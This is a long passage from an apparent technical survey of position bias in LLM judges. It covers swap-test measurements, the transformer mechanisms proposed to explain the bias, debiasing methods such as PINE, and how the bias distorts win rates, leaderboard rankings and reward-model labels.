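The "other changes" are cases such as a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Of the 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the summary shown second in both orders on 27.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 79.4%. Reports also commonly give these counts as shares of only the order-dependent verdicts, which are 83% and 87%. Those shares make the two judges look about equally biased, but GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 67% of pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 9%.

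Zhang and colleagues estimate β at −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to their model, if two summaries were equally good and the judge didn't call a tie, GPT-4o-mini would pick the second about 76% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 99%.

The simplest explanation for the apparent disagreement over GPT-4o-mini is that only the second study measured a position effect. Even if the first study also found a real position bias, the results may not conflict, because a judge can favour different positions on different material. Gemini 1.0 Pro did so across two benchmarks, and Perplexity Decider favoured the first position when judging humour and the second when judging helpfulness.

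The quality of the responses might explain some of these reversals. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that language models choosing between résumés or colours favoured the first option when all the options were good and later options when quality was lower. The two studies fit this pattern, since Yagubyan's responses scored above 9 out of 10, while many of the SummEval summaries come from older and weaker systems. But the studies also differ in task, prompt and the amount of randomness, and nobody has tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of responses while varying only their quality.

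Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias varied widely between settings. When Norman and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench, one position won only about 54% of the time. On the news summaries, the second position won about 90% of the time or more. The summaries may have seemed closer in quality to each other, and the prompt for them allowed only a one-letter reply, but we don't know which difference was responsible. Developers should measure a judge's bias by running the swap on their own prompts and responses, because a published figure for the same model may be far off.

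### Consistent judges that are wrong

A judge that always picked the longer response would be terrible, but it would have perfect position consistency, perfect repetition stability and a preference fairness of zero.

A judge that often changes its verdict when the responses are swapped can't be highly accurate, but a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate either. If one response really is better and the judge picks different winners in the two orders, exactly one of its verdicts is right. It therefore gets half credit on its inconsistent pairs, and could be right or wrong on all the others. If a judge is consistent on 90% of pairs, its accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

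Norman and colleagues' results show that this is a practical problem. The table compares how strongly each judge favoured one position on MT-Bench with how often it chose the correct response on JudgeBench, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Lean towards one position | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 69.6% |
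| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 64.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini had a much smaller lean than GPT-5.4 but was wrong far more often, so a developer who chose between them on position bias alone would pick the worse judge. The two columns come from different benchmarks, so the smaller model may have had a larger lean on the harder questions, but its small lean on MT-Bench did not indicate how often it would be wrong.

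Swap tests also miss biases that move with the response. Agrawal and Mamidi told the judges that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, and then reversed the claim. Perplexity Decider changed its choice of the funnier text on 40% of pairs, although it almost never did so when given the same prompt again. The position of summaries did not affect Clef Flash, but it was 32 percentage points more likely to choose a summary when it was labeled human-written than when it was labeled AI-written. If such a claim stayed with one response during an order swap, the judge could pick that response both times and pass the test.

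## Why the order of two responses changes a model's verdict

An LLM judge receives the question and both responses as one continuous text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every word gathers information from other words, a step called attention, and carries an updated version of itself to the next layer. (The units are really tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that order can enter this process in only two ways. One is the rule that decides which words can attend to which, and the other is the position encoding, which tells the model where each word stands. (This team is separate from the Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA and from the WorldPM team.)

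### Attention to earlier words only

Most language models use causal attention, so they process each word using the words before it but not those after it. A judge therefore processes the first response with no information about the second, but it can take the first into account while processing the second, and might detect that the second leaves out a step. The verdict can draw on both responses, but swapping them changes which one the model processes with information about the other.

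This explains why order can matter but not which response gains, since reading one response beside the other could expose its faults or its strengths. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the direction of the bias by following information through many layers. A toy model with four blocks of text illustrates the idea: the question, the first response, the second response and the place where the verdict goes. Suppose each block attends equally to itself and to every block before it. The table shows how much of the verdict's information comes from each block.

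| Layers | Question | First response | Second response | Verdict's own place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

With one layer, the two responses influence the verdict equally. With two, the first response also has an indirect influence, because the model's representation of the second response already includes information from the first. By the third layer, the first response has about three times the influence of the second. Wu and colleagues prove that even when attention is unequal, the first word's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about, as long as the model's weights stay within bounds.

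But if a verdict draws mostly on the first response, an obvious mistake in that response could count against it more heavily. To predict that the first response will win, the theory must also assume that a judge tends to favour whatever it draws on most.

### Links that weaken with distance

Position encoding usually has the opposite effect, favouring the second response because it is closer to the verdict. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the numbers that represent each word by an angle that grows with the word's position, so the match between two words depends on how far apart they are. In practice, the match tends to weaken with distance.

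A simpler encoding multiplies attention by e^(−m) for each word of distance, where m sets the strength of the decay. Wu and colleagues calculate that in a model with t layers, the most influential word is then about t / (e^m − 1) words back. If m is 0.1, that is 228 words back with 24 layers and 456 with 48. If each response is 300 words long, the most influential word would be in the second response for the 24-layer model and in the first for the 48-layer model. By this calculation, response length should matter too, but Shi and colleagues found in their swap tests that it had little effect on position consistency.

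Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks to look up the label of one item among eight, with the answer equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more. Both position encodings reduced this bias, but RoPE reduced it less than the simple decay did.

This theory predicts that influence collapses onto the first word, which doesn't happen in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to residual connections, which Wu and colleagues' proof leaves out. Because of these connections, each layer adds to the information a word already carries instead of replacing it, so late words keep more of their influence. With the connections included, the theory often predicts a U-shape, with most influence at the start and end of the text. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset,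 the average distance between predicted and measured influence fell from 0.62 to 0.09.

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found the U-shape in untrained networks with random weights, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The late peak in Chowdhury's calculation is at the last word, which in a judge's prompt often belongs to an instruction such as "reply with A or B". Both responses then lie between the peaks, where the curve is slightly higher for the first.

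### Making attention between the responses symmetric

If causal attention and position encoding are the only ways for order to enter, removing the asymmetry from both should make the verdict independent of order. Wang and colleagues do this with a method called PINE, which needs no training:

1. The model processes the instructions and the question as usual.
2. Words in each response can attend to the whole of the other response, in both directions. Within a response, words still attend only to earlier words, so sentences keep their order.
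3. For each word, PINE measures how strongly it attends to each response when the position encoding is switched off. It averages over the length of the response, because in early trials a simple sum favoured longer responses.
4. PINE assigns new positions from these measurements. A response counts as the last one while the model is processing it. For words that come after both responses, the response with the stronger link counts as the nearer one.
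5. The model repeats this in every layer.

No step uses the original order of the two blocks of text, so swapping them cannot change the result. The proof assumes that each response keeps its label. Swapping the labels A and B as well gives the model different text, which could still change its verdict.

Wang and colleagues tested nine models on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better. PINE helped most on the reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that each of five models judged correctly.

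| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Compared with a random order, PINE raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by an average of 7.1 points across the nine models. But if the better response comes first half the time, random-order accuracy should be close to the midpoint between the accuracies for the two fixed orders. For Llama 3 8B the midpoint is 73.2, yet the reported figure is 65.3, lower than with either fixed order. Measured against the midpoints, PINE gains almost nothing for that model and about 3.5 points on average. Over the whole of RewardBench, the average gain shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.8. PINE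 makes verdicts independent of order, but it probably improves accuracy by less than reported.

PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary call, roughly the same as judging a pair in both orders. Combining verdicts from both orders gave Llama 3 8B 69.0% on the reasoning pairs, so PINE did somewhat better in a similar time. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have. *Set-LLM* (2025) builds the same kind of independence into the model's architecture.

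An older method also removes the effect of order by blocking all attention between the responses and giving them the same positions. Llama 3 8B got only 56.5% of the reasoning pairs right with this method. A judge seems to benefit from comparing the responses as it reads them.

### Preferring a slot or preferring a letter

An ordinary order swap doesn't show whether a model prefers the first slot or the letter A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two preferences using exam questions. (They are not the Zheng and colleagues who tested judges on MT-Bench.) Llama 30B answered 53.1% of the questions correctly with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always option A, and 41.2% when it was always option D.

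The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, they shuffled the letters, so the options might be labelled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A model that favours certain slots should then stop favouring particular letters. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option, so any remaining bias had to come from the slot.

One measure of bias is how much a model's success rate varies with the letter or slot of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of that rate was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with the letters removed. Across 20 models, removing the letters cut the average standard deviation from 12.4 points to 6.0. It also reduced bias in most models when there were only two options, as in a pairwise comparison.

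The remaining slot bias was small in some models and large in others. In Llama 2 13B, the total bias rose from 7.5 to 9.6 after the letters were removed. That could happen if the model's preferences for letters and slots had been partly cancelling each other out.

The removal experiment also changed how the researchers obtained the answers, which weakens it. They compared the probabilities of single letters in the open models when the options had letters, but compared the probabilities of whole options, adjusted for length, when the letters were removed. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling experiment and found that the results varied too much between models to rule out slot bias. When it replaced the letters with rare symbols, models still preferred some symbols to others.

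So label bias is real, but its share of the total is uncertain. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024), which corrects judges using prompts with the positions or the labels exchanged, says there is no consensus on which bias dominates. Agrawal and Mamidi varied positions and labels separately and found that the larger effect depended on the judge and the task, which suggests there may be no general answer.

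### What training data can do

Wu and colleagues also trained their small networks on data in which the answer was always tied to the first or the last item. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends over the middle, while a network with causal attention and no encoding learned to favour only the start. Training data can therefore create a bias towards either end, but the architecture limits which biases a model can learn.

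More direct evidence comes from search models, which match queries to documents. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes training eight search models with different architectures on documents where the position of the relevant text was controlled. The training data determined the direction of the bias. The paper also notes that search models without causal attention often favour early text, so causal attention can't explain the bias in those models.

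This may not apply to judges, which do a different task and learn from far more varied text. The training data alone also doesn't determine the direction of the bias. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes favoured different letters in the exam questions, although they had learned from the same data.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before choosing makes a judge less sensitive to order. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges were more consistent across the two orders in thinking mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges comparing pairs had fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders when they did not write out their reasoning. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), where small models made economic choices,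 reasoning raised the estimated position bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 2.63. It also raised the bias of two other models and reversed its direction for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14. The paper suggests that the reasoning may rationalise the bias or make the choice depend on what the model happened to write first.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) helps explain why these results differ. Developers can save money by not having a judge write an answer and instead taking whichever of the two verdict labels is more likely to be its first word. But sometimes the most likely first word is neither label, because the judge was about to start an explanation. This happened on 12% to 49% of the JudgeBench pairs for three small Qwen 3 judges, even though the prompt asked for a single character.

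Villuri and colleagues examined 924 such pairs. When the judges had to start with their verdict, it changed with the order on 89.7% of the pairs, and in all but two of those cases they picked the first response both times. When the judges could write before deciding, the verdict changed on 47.5% of the pairs, close to the 50% a coin toss would give. Their accuracy on these pairs was also close to chance. Writing first mostly removed the bias toward the first response but did not help the judges find the better one.

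Claude Haiku 4.5 was strongly biased towards the second slot in the summary test by Zhang and colleagues, which allowed only a one-letter reply. Forcing such a short reply may expose a judge's default slot without determining whether it is the first or the second.

A judge may default to one slot even when it can declare a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 40 pairs of identical written responses, and it declared a tie on all of them, but it picked a winner every time both responses were blank. It also picked the same slot in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs of differently worded responses that met the same requirements. A tie option evidently doesn't help if the judge treats any difference in wording as a difference in quality.

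### Testing the causes against changes of direction

A complete explanation has to account for both judges that favour the first response and judges that favour the second. We can test explanations against Wang and colleagues' RewardBench results, which give each judge's accuracy when the better response is always first and when it is always second. From these two figures we can calculate how often each judge chose the first response, assuming it always chose one of the two.

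| Judge | Pairs | First response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 4B | All | 26% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | All | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | Difficult chat | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, no attention between responses | Reasoning | 39% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Reasoning | 54% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, no attention between responses | Reasoning | 58% |

If causal attention explains position bias, models should favour the first response, and deeper models should favour it more strongly. The Qwen 1.5 family roughly fits this, since its two smallest models favour the second response and its two largest favour the first. Llama 3 8B doesn't fit, because it favours one position on reasoning pairs and the other on chat pairs, even though its layers and weights are the same for both.

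In theory, position encoding and residual connections should make a model lean towards the second response. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of position encoding by blocking attention between the responses while leaving their positions unchanged. Llama 3 8B then switched to favouring the second response, as predicted, but Qwen 1.5 7B, which also uses RoPE, leaned further towards the first. The opposing forces may be real, but evidently we can't predict their balance from the architecture.

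A preference for a letter also predicts the direction of the bias, but only once someone has measured which letter the judge prefers. A fixed preference can't explain a reversal between tasks that use the same letters. Training data could explain reversals like Llama's, because a model could learn that the better item tends to come first in one kind of text and last in another. But since training data could account for a bias in either direction, this explanation is hard to test unless researchers control the data, as they did for the search models.

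The explanations based on one-way reading of the responses and on a judge's failure to decide between them predict that order will matter, but not which position the judge will favor. They best fit the swap-test finding that verdicts change most often when the judge can't tell the responses apart. Which position a judge favors probably depends on how its architecture, training and prompt combine. To find out how much of this preference comes from training, researchers could train copies of one judge on the same pairs, placing the better response first more often for some copies and second more often for others, and then run the order swap on new tasks.

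## What position bias does to win rates and rankings

Whatever makes a judge favour one slot, the harm depends on how people use its verdicts. We can estimate it with the model that Zhang and colleagues used for order swaps, which adds a kind of home advantage to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simpler notation, let d be the quality gap in favour of the first response (their 2θ) and b the judge's bias towards the first slot (their 2β):

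P(judge picks the first response) = σ(d + b)

### A better response that loses

Suppose one response is better by 0.5 and the judge has a bias of 0.8 towards the first slot. An unbiased judge would pick the better response σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. The biased judge picks it σ(0.5 + 0.8) = 79% of the time when it comes first and σ(0.5 − 0.8) = 43% of the time when it comes second. A developer who always put it second would conclude that the worse response was better.

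With a random order, the better response wins 61% of the time, the average of 79% in the favored position and 43% in the other. This is slightly below the 62% it would win without bias. Because σ flattens towards its ends, the bias adds 16 points in the favored position but subtracts 20 in the other.

A bias of 0.8 is strong but realistic. Over balanced orders, this judge would pick the first response 68% of the time. That is a lean of 0.18, close to the 0.192 of the most biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested. On news summaries, Zhang and colleagues' estimates correspond to a bias of 1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both towards the second slot.

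The table shows how biases of these sizes affect the same better response. The last column gives the number of randomly ordered comparisons needed for that response's lead to exceed twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

| Size of bias | Wins in favoured slot | Wins in other slot | Wins in random order | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 63 |
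| 0.8 | 79% | 43% | 61% | 86 |
| 1.14 | 84% | 35% | 59% | 116 |
| 4.7 | 99% | 1% | 50.5% | about 46,000 |

Randomizing the order stops the bias from helping one side, but it can't restore the information lost when verdicts depend on position. With a bias of 4.7, position determines nearly every verdict, and the better response leads by half a percentage point.

### What to do when the two orders disagree

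A developer can instead run the judge in both orders. If we treat the two verdicts as independent, the example with a bias of 0.8 has three outcomes:

- The better response wins both times: 0.786 × 0.426 = 33.4%.
- The worse response wins both times: 0.214 × 0.574 = 12.3%.
- Each response wins once: the remaining 54.3%.

The usual rule is to count a disagreement between the two orders as a tie. Zheng and colleagues used it in 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. If a tie is worth half a win, the better response scores 33.4 + 27.2 = 60.6%, the same 61% as with random order. The scores must match because both methods weight the two orders equally.

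The second call makes the result steadier because the favored position no longer goes to one response at random on each question. This matters most for very biased judges. With a bias of 4.7, reaching the threshold in the table would take about 1,900 calls when judging both orders, compared with about 46,000 in random order. With a bias of 0.8, it would take 74 calls instead of 86. These figures assume the same quality gap on every question. Real gaps vary, so a developer with a mildly biased judge and plenty of questions may do better to use the extra calls on new questions.

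Counting disagreements as ties also loses information. A tie could mean that the responses are equally good or that the judge favoured the same position both times, and in this example more than half the pairs end up as ties. Scores can preserve some of this information. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for running these evaluations, has the judge score each response from 0 to 10 and converts the difference into a probability, σ(0.3 × difference). Suppose a judge gives response A a 9 and response B a 5 in one order, then gives A a 6 and B a 7 after the swap. A rule based on winners records a tie. The probabilities for A are 77% and 43%, so their average still favours A, at 60%.

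Another option is to discard the disagreements. Of every 100 pairs, 45.7 remain, and the better response wins 33.4 of those, or 73%, which overstates its true advantage. The log-odds of winning both times rather than losing both times are (d + b) + (d − b) = 2d, so the bias cancels but the quality gap doubles, and σ(1.0) is 73%. Obtaining 100 usable verdicts would also take about 437 calls.

The 73% is the chance that the judge picked the better response when it picked the same one in both orders. This figure is useful to someone who has to choose a response, but it shouldn't go on a leaderboard as a win rate.

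How much discarding disagreements exaggerates the win rate depends on the assumption that the verdicts in the two orders are independent. Some questions have an obvious winner, and on these the judge will tend to give the same verdict in both orders, so real verdicts should disagree on less than 54% of pairs. They must disagree on at least 36% here, because the better response's win rate differs by 36 points between the two orders. At that minimum, discarding gives a win rate of 67% instead of 73%. Counting disagreements as ties gives 61% in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for reporting win rates.

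### How Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of position bias. It compared answers to 80 questions by ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with ChatGPT as the judge. Vicuna won on 66 questions (82.5%) when its answers came second, but on only two when they came first.

The judge's prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect its judgment. Vicuna's win rate across both orders was 42.5%, so its 66 wins depended on always putting its response in the favourable position.

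In the same contest, GPT-4 favored the first response instead, with Vicuna winning 51.3% when it came first and 23.8% when it came second. The order could change the apparent winner only when the contest was close. Against the weaker Alpaca-13B, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 92.5% in both orders.

Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the judges' position bias. They asked for an explanation before the scores, sampled three evaluations with the responses in each order, and averaged all the scores. They checked the results against the majority verdict (win, tie or loss) of three of the researchers, who judged the 80 pairs themselves.

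| Method | GPT-4 agrees with key | ChatGPT agrees with key |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one answer | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, one answer | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, six answers in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three answers in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The full method added about 10 points for GPT-4 and 14 for ChatGPT, but most of the gain came from explaining first and averaging several answers. The last two rows give the fairest test of the swap because they cost the same. Between them, swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or one to three questions out of 80. Random order had already evened out the bias in the other rows, so we shouldn't expect the swap to add much on average.

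The team also sent the 20% of questions with the least stable verdicts to people, which raised agreement to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT, similar to the individual researchers' average of 71.7%. The method could not get any of those 16 questions wrong, because the majority verdict that settled them was also the answer key. The individual researchers had an advantage too, because their own votes helped to form the majority.

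### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Many leaderboards compare each system with one fixed baseline and rank them by win rate. This works well if preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested for transitivity on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline.

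GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair within four trios of models in both orders, twice per order. The four probabilities were averaged, and an average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% of the instructions when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when all three were close.

Most of these cases were combinations with ties, which the definition also covers, rather than true cycles. For example, A might tie with B and B with C, while A beats C. That isn't very strange, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie band, the share for the close trio fell from 8.5% to 2.9% (23 instructions). If the judge had tossed a coin for each pair, we would expect cycles on 25% of instructions.

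Position bias is closely linked to the non-transitive cases. In the close trio, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 27% of the instructions, and only one of these instructions was non-transitive. Of the remaining instructions, where at least one winner changed with the order, 67 were non-transitive.

Order may not have caused all 67 cases, because responses of similar quality make both changed winners and non-transitivity more likely. A better test is whether balancing the order removes the cases. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with one random order per pair. The table counts the non-transitive cases among the instructions where a winner had changed with the order.

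| Trio | One random order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 44 | 32 |
| One far ahead of two close models | 64 | 47 |
| Two close models far ahead of one | 57 | 32 |
| All three close | 81 | 67 |

Using both orders removed 17% to 44% of the non-transitive cases. Some of that reduction may come from averaging more answers, which also reduces random noise. Position bias therefore explains a substantial part of the non-transitivity, but probably less than half. The reduction was smallest for the close trio, where non-transitivity was most common.

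Two other results suggest that the problems are partly separate. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning first, it kept all three winners on 37% of the instructions instead of 27%, but the non-transitive cases rose from 68 to 153. Perhaps reasoning pushes each verdict closer to certainty, so opposite verdicts average to an exact tie more often. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, changed at least one winner on over 96% of the instructions, but without the tie band its preferences were non-transitive on 2% or fewer. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, decided its averaged verdicts and so kept them transitive.

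The cycles mostly disappeared at the level of whole models. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found none when they had each pair of responses judged in both orders, and a few when they used a single random order. In one of these, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Judging each pair of responses in both orders can't stop the ranking from depending on the baseline model. Even with both orders, GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus more often than GPT-4o did (72% to 68%), but GPT-4o did slightly better against Llama 3 70B (68% to 67%). Only four of the 20 models kept the same rank across all baselines.

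Xu and colleagues instead had every model play every other, which takes 190 pairings for 20 models, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After a correction for response length, this raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose a tournament that matches each new model with about five opponents of similar strength, which gave nearly identical results.

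### How benchmarks handle order

Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, always has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. Version 2.0 compares each model with a fixed baseline, which is OpenAI's o3-mini for the 500 technical prompts. The judge picks one of five verdicts, which range from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better, with a tie in the middle.

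When a judge's verdicts differ between the two answer orders, Arena-Hard counts both instead of recording a tie. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one and a tie as half. If a judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the new model gets one win and one loss. If it strongly prefers the new model's answer in one order and slightly prefers the baseline's in the other, the new model gets three wins and one loss.

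By default, MT-Bench has the judge grade each answer alone from 1 to 10. Lushtaku and colleagues let users judge both orders but keep a cheaper mode with one order for large runs. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges rank five responses, which are shown in a random order on each call. Judging all 120 possible orders would be impractical. A response's chance of ranking first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

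Yorke's experiment shows that verdicts can still change between runs when the judge sees both orders. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times, always in both orders and with the same instructions. The outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21% of the prompts, but GPT-4.1 mini's total score moved by about one point between runs because about as many changes went one way as the other. Yorke chose two models that were almost evenly matched, so outcomes would probably change less often on most benchmarks.

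Yorke also tried a version in which the judge had fewer instructions and gave only its verdict, without reasoning. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while reruns changed only 5.6% of outcomes. Yorke concludes that this judge calls far more ties. But Yorke counts a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders average to zero, so the judge may instead slightly prefer whichever answer comes first. Those verdicts would also average to zero and be just as stable across reruns. We'd need the separate verdicts for each order to distinguish the two explanations.

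### When the bias cancels in a ranking

In a ranking of many systems, position bias mostly cancels if each system appears first as often as second, against opponents of similar strength. Randomizing the order achieves this balance approximately, and judging each pair in both orders achieves it exactly. Without it, equally good systems can have different win rates. If the judge has a bias of 0.8 and one of two equal systems appears first in three quarters of the comparisons, that system will win 59% of them.

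When presentation order is balanced, even a very biased judge can produce a decent ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judge models compare pairs of texts from a set of 200 school texts and pick the one in each pair that was easier to understand. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and for the rest it almost always chose the text shown first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with one based on teachers' choices. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, but the correlation for its ranking was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

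Gemma 3 4B could do this because its useful verdicts came from the pairs that matter most for the overall ranking. It was consistent on 46% of the pairs that teachers rated furthest apart and on 9% of the closest pairs. Confusing two neighbours barely changes a ranking of 200 texts, but putting a very hard text above a very easy one makes the ranking noticeably less accurate. Across both text collections in the study, a judge's consistency on the most distant pairs correlated strongly with the accuracy of its ranking (0.90), while its consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). But the best judges reached a ranking accuracy of about 0.83, so a judge that can't order the middle of the list does end up with a less accurate ranking.

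The bias doesn't cancel if the baseline always has the same slot. Every system's win rate then shifts in the same direction, which might seem harmless, since all the systems get the same advantage or handicap. But the size of the shift depends on how close each system's contests are. Suppose system X is better than the baseline by 0.5 on every question. System Y is better by 3 on half the questions and worse by 1.5 on the other half. If the baseline always comes first and the judge has a bias of 0.8, we get these win rates:

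| System | No bias | Baseline always first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 61% |
| Y | 57% | 50% | 58% |

The fixed slot puts Y ahead of X because the bias easily overturns X's small leads but not most of Y's results. Judging each pair in both orders restores the correct ranking. The problem can occur even when the bias is the same for every system. In practice the bias might vary between systems, which would make the problem worse.

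Balancing the order also protects rankings less when systems are close, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard. The bias shrinks the differences between them, so the remaining noise can determine which system ranks first. In Yorke's three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models because several others were within about two points of it.

Position bias doesn't average out in a one-off decision, such as choosing which of two answers to send to a user. In the worked example, the judge has a 61% chance of picking the better answer if the order is random, but that averages a 79% chance in one order and a 43% chance in the other. Running both orders helps by showing when the judge's choices disagree, but about half the cases then have to be decided another way.

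A judge can choose the same response in both orders and still be wrong. Yorke tested two models' code on the three worked examples included in one programming prompt. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, while o3-mini's passed them all. In May, GPT-4.1 judged the pair in both orders and gave a decisive win to the program that failed. In August, with the same instructions, it preferred the one that worked.

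## What response pairs and position bias do to reward models

Position bias can reach a Bradley–Terry reward model only through its training labels, because the model scores one response at a time. A generative reward model that takes both responses as input can show position bias each time it compares them.

### Bias in the labels

Suppose the judge from the worked example, which has a bias of 0.8 towards the first slot, labels pairs in which one response is better by 0.5. Bradley–Terry training fits the score difference to the share of wins. If the better response wins a share p of the comparisons, the fitted difference is ln(p / (1 − p)).

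| Order during labelling | Better response wins | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, unbiased judge | 62% | 0.50 |
| Random order | 61% | 0.43 |
| Better response always first | 79% | 1.30 |
| Better response always second | 43% | −0.30 |

If the order of the responses is random, the reward model can't learn to favour a slot, because its input doesn't include the slots. Instead, it learns too small a difference between the two responses. For the two judges of news summaries, with biases of 1.14 and 4.7, the learned difference would be 0.37 and 0.02, respectively. Shrinking all differences by the same factor would do little harm in GRPO, which divides the scores by their spread. But at 0.02 the labels are almost pure noise, and a developer would need a very large number of them.

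Position bias does more harm when the order of responses is fixed than when it is random. Suppose a judge favours whichever response comes first, and a developer always shows it responses from a chatbot that often uses bullet points first. The reward model's input includes the bullet points but not the order, so the model will learn to score bullet points higher for a preference that was due to position. A chatbot trained on those scores will then write more bullet points.

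People's labels seem to have much less of this problem. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators preferred the second response on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. With about 9,000 pairs, that gap is too large to be chance. The paper gives two possible reasons: better models may have written more of the second responses, or the response people read last may have made a stronger impression. The same annotators' separate helpfulness scores also favored the second response (39.3% against 33.9%), but they don't settle the question because the annotators scored the responses in sequence too.

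Even if position caused the whole gap, the bias for evenly matched responses would be only about 0.13, and random ordering would leave the learned difference at almost exactly 0.5.

The claim that order enters a Bradley–Terry model only through labels needs one qualification. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds position bias in strong reward models when the text itself contains a list of answer options. This bias concerns the order of options within one text, not the order of two responses.

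### Labels written by AI

Many developers now replace human labellers with a language model, a method called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with an AI's estimate of it. The results can match those from human labels on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but the AI's biases carry over into training.

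Researchers noticed position bias early on. The acknowledgements in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) thank a colleague for pointing it out. *HRLAIF* (2024) cites that paper among the studies showing that swapping the order of two responses can change an AI labeller's preference, and includes a step to remove the bias before training the reward model.

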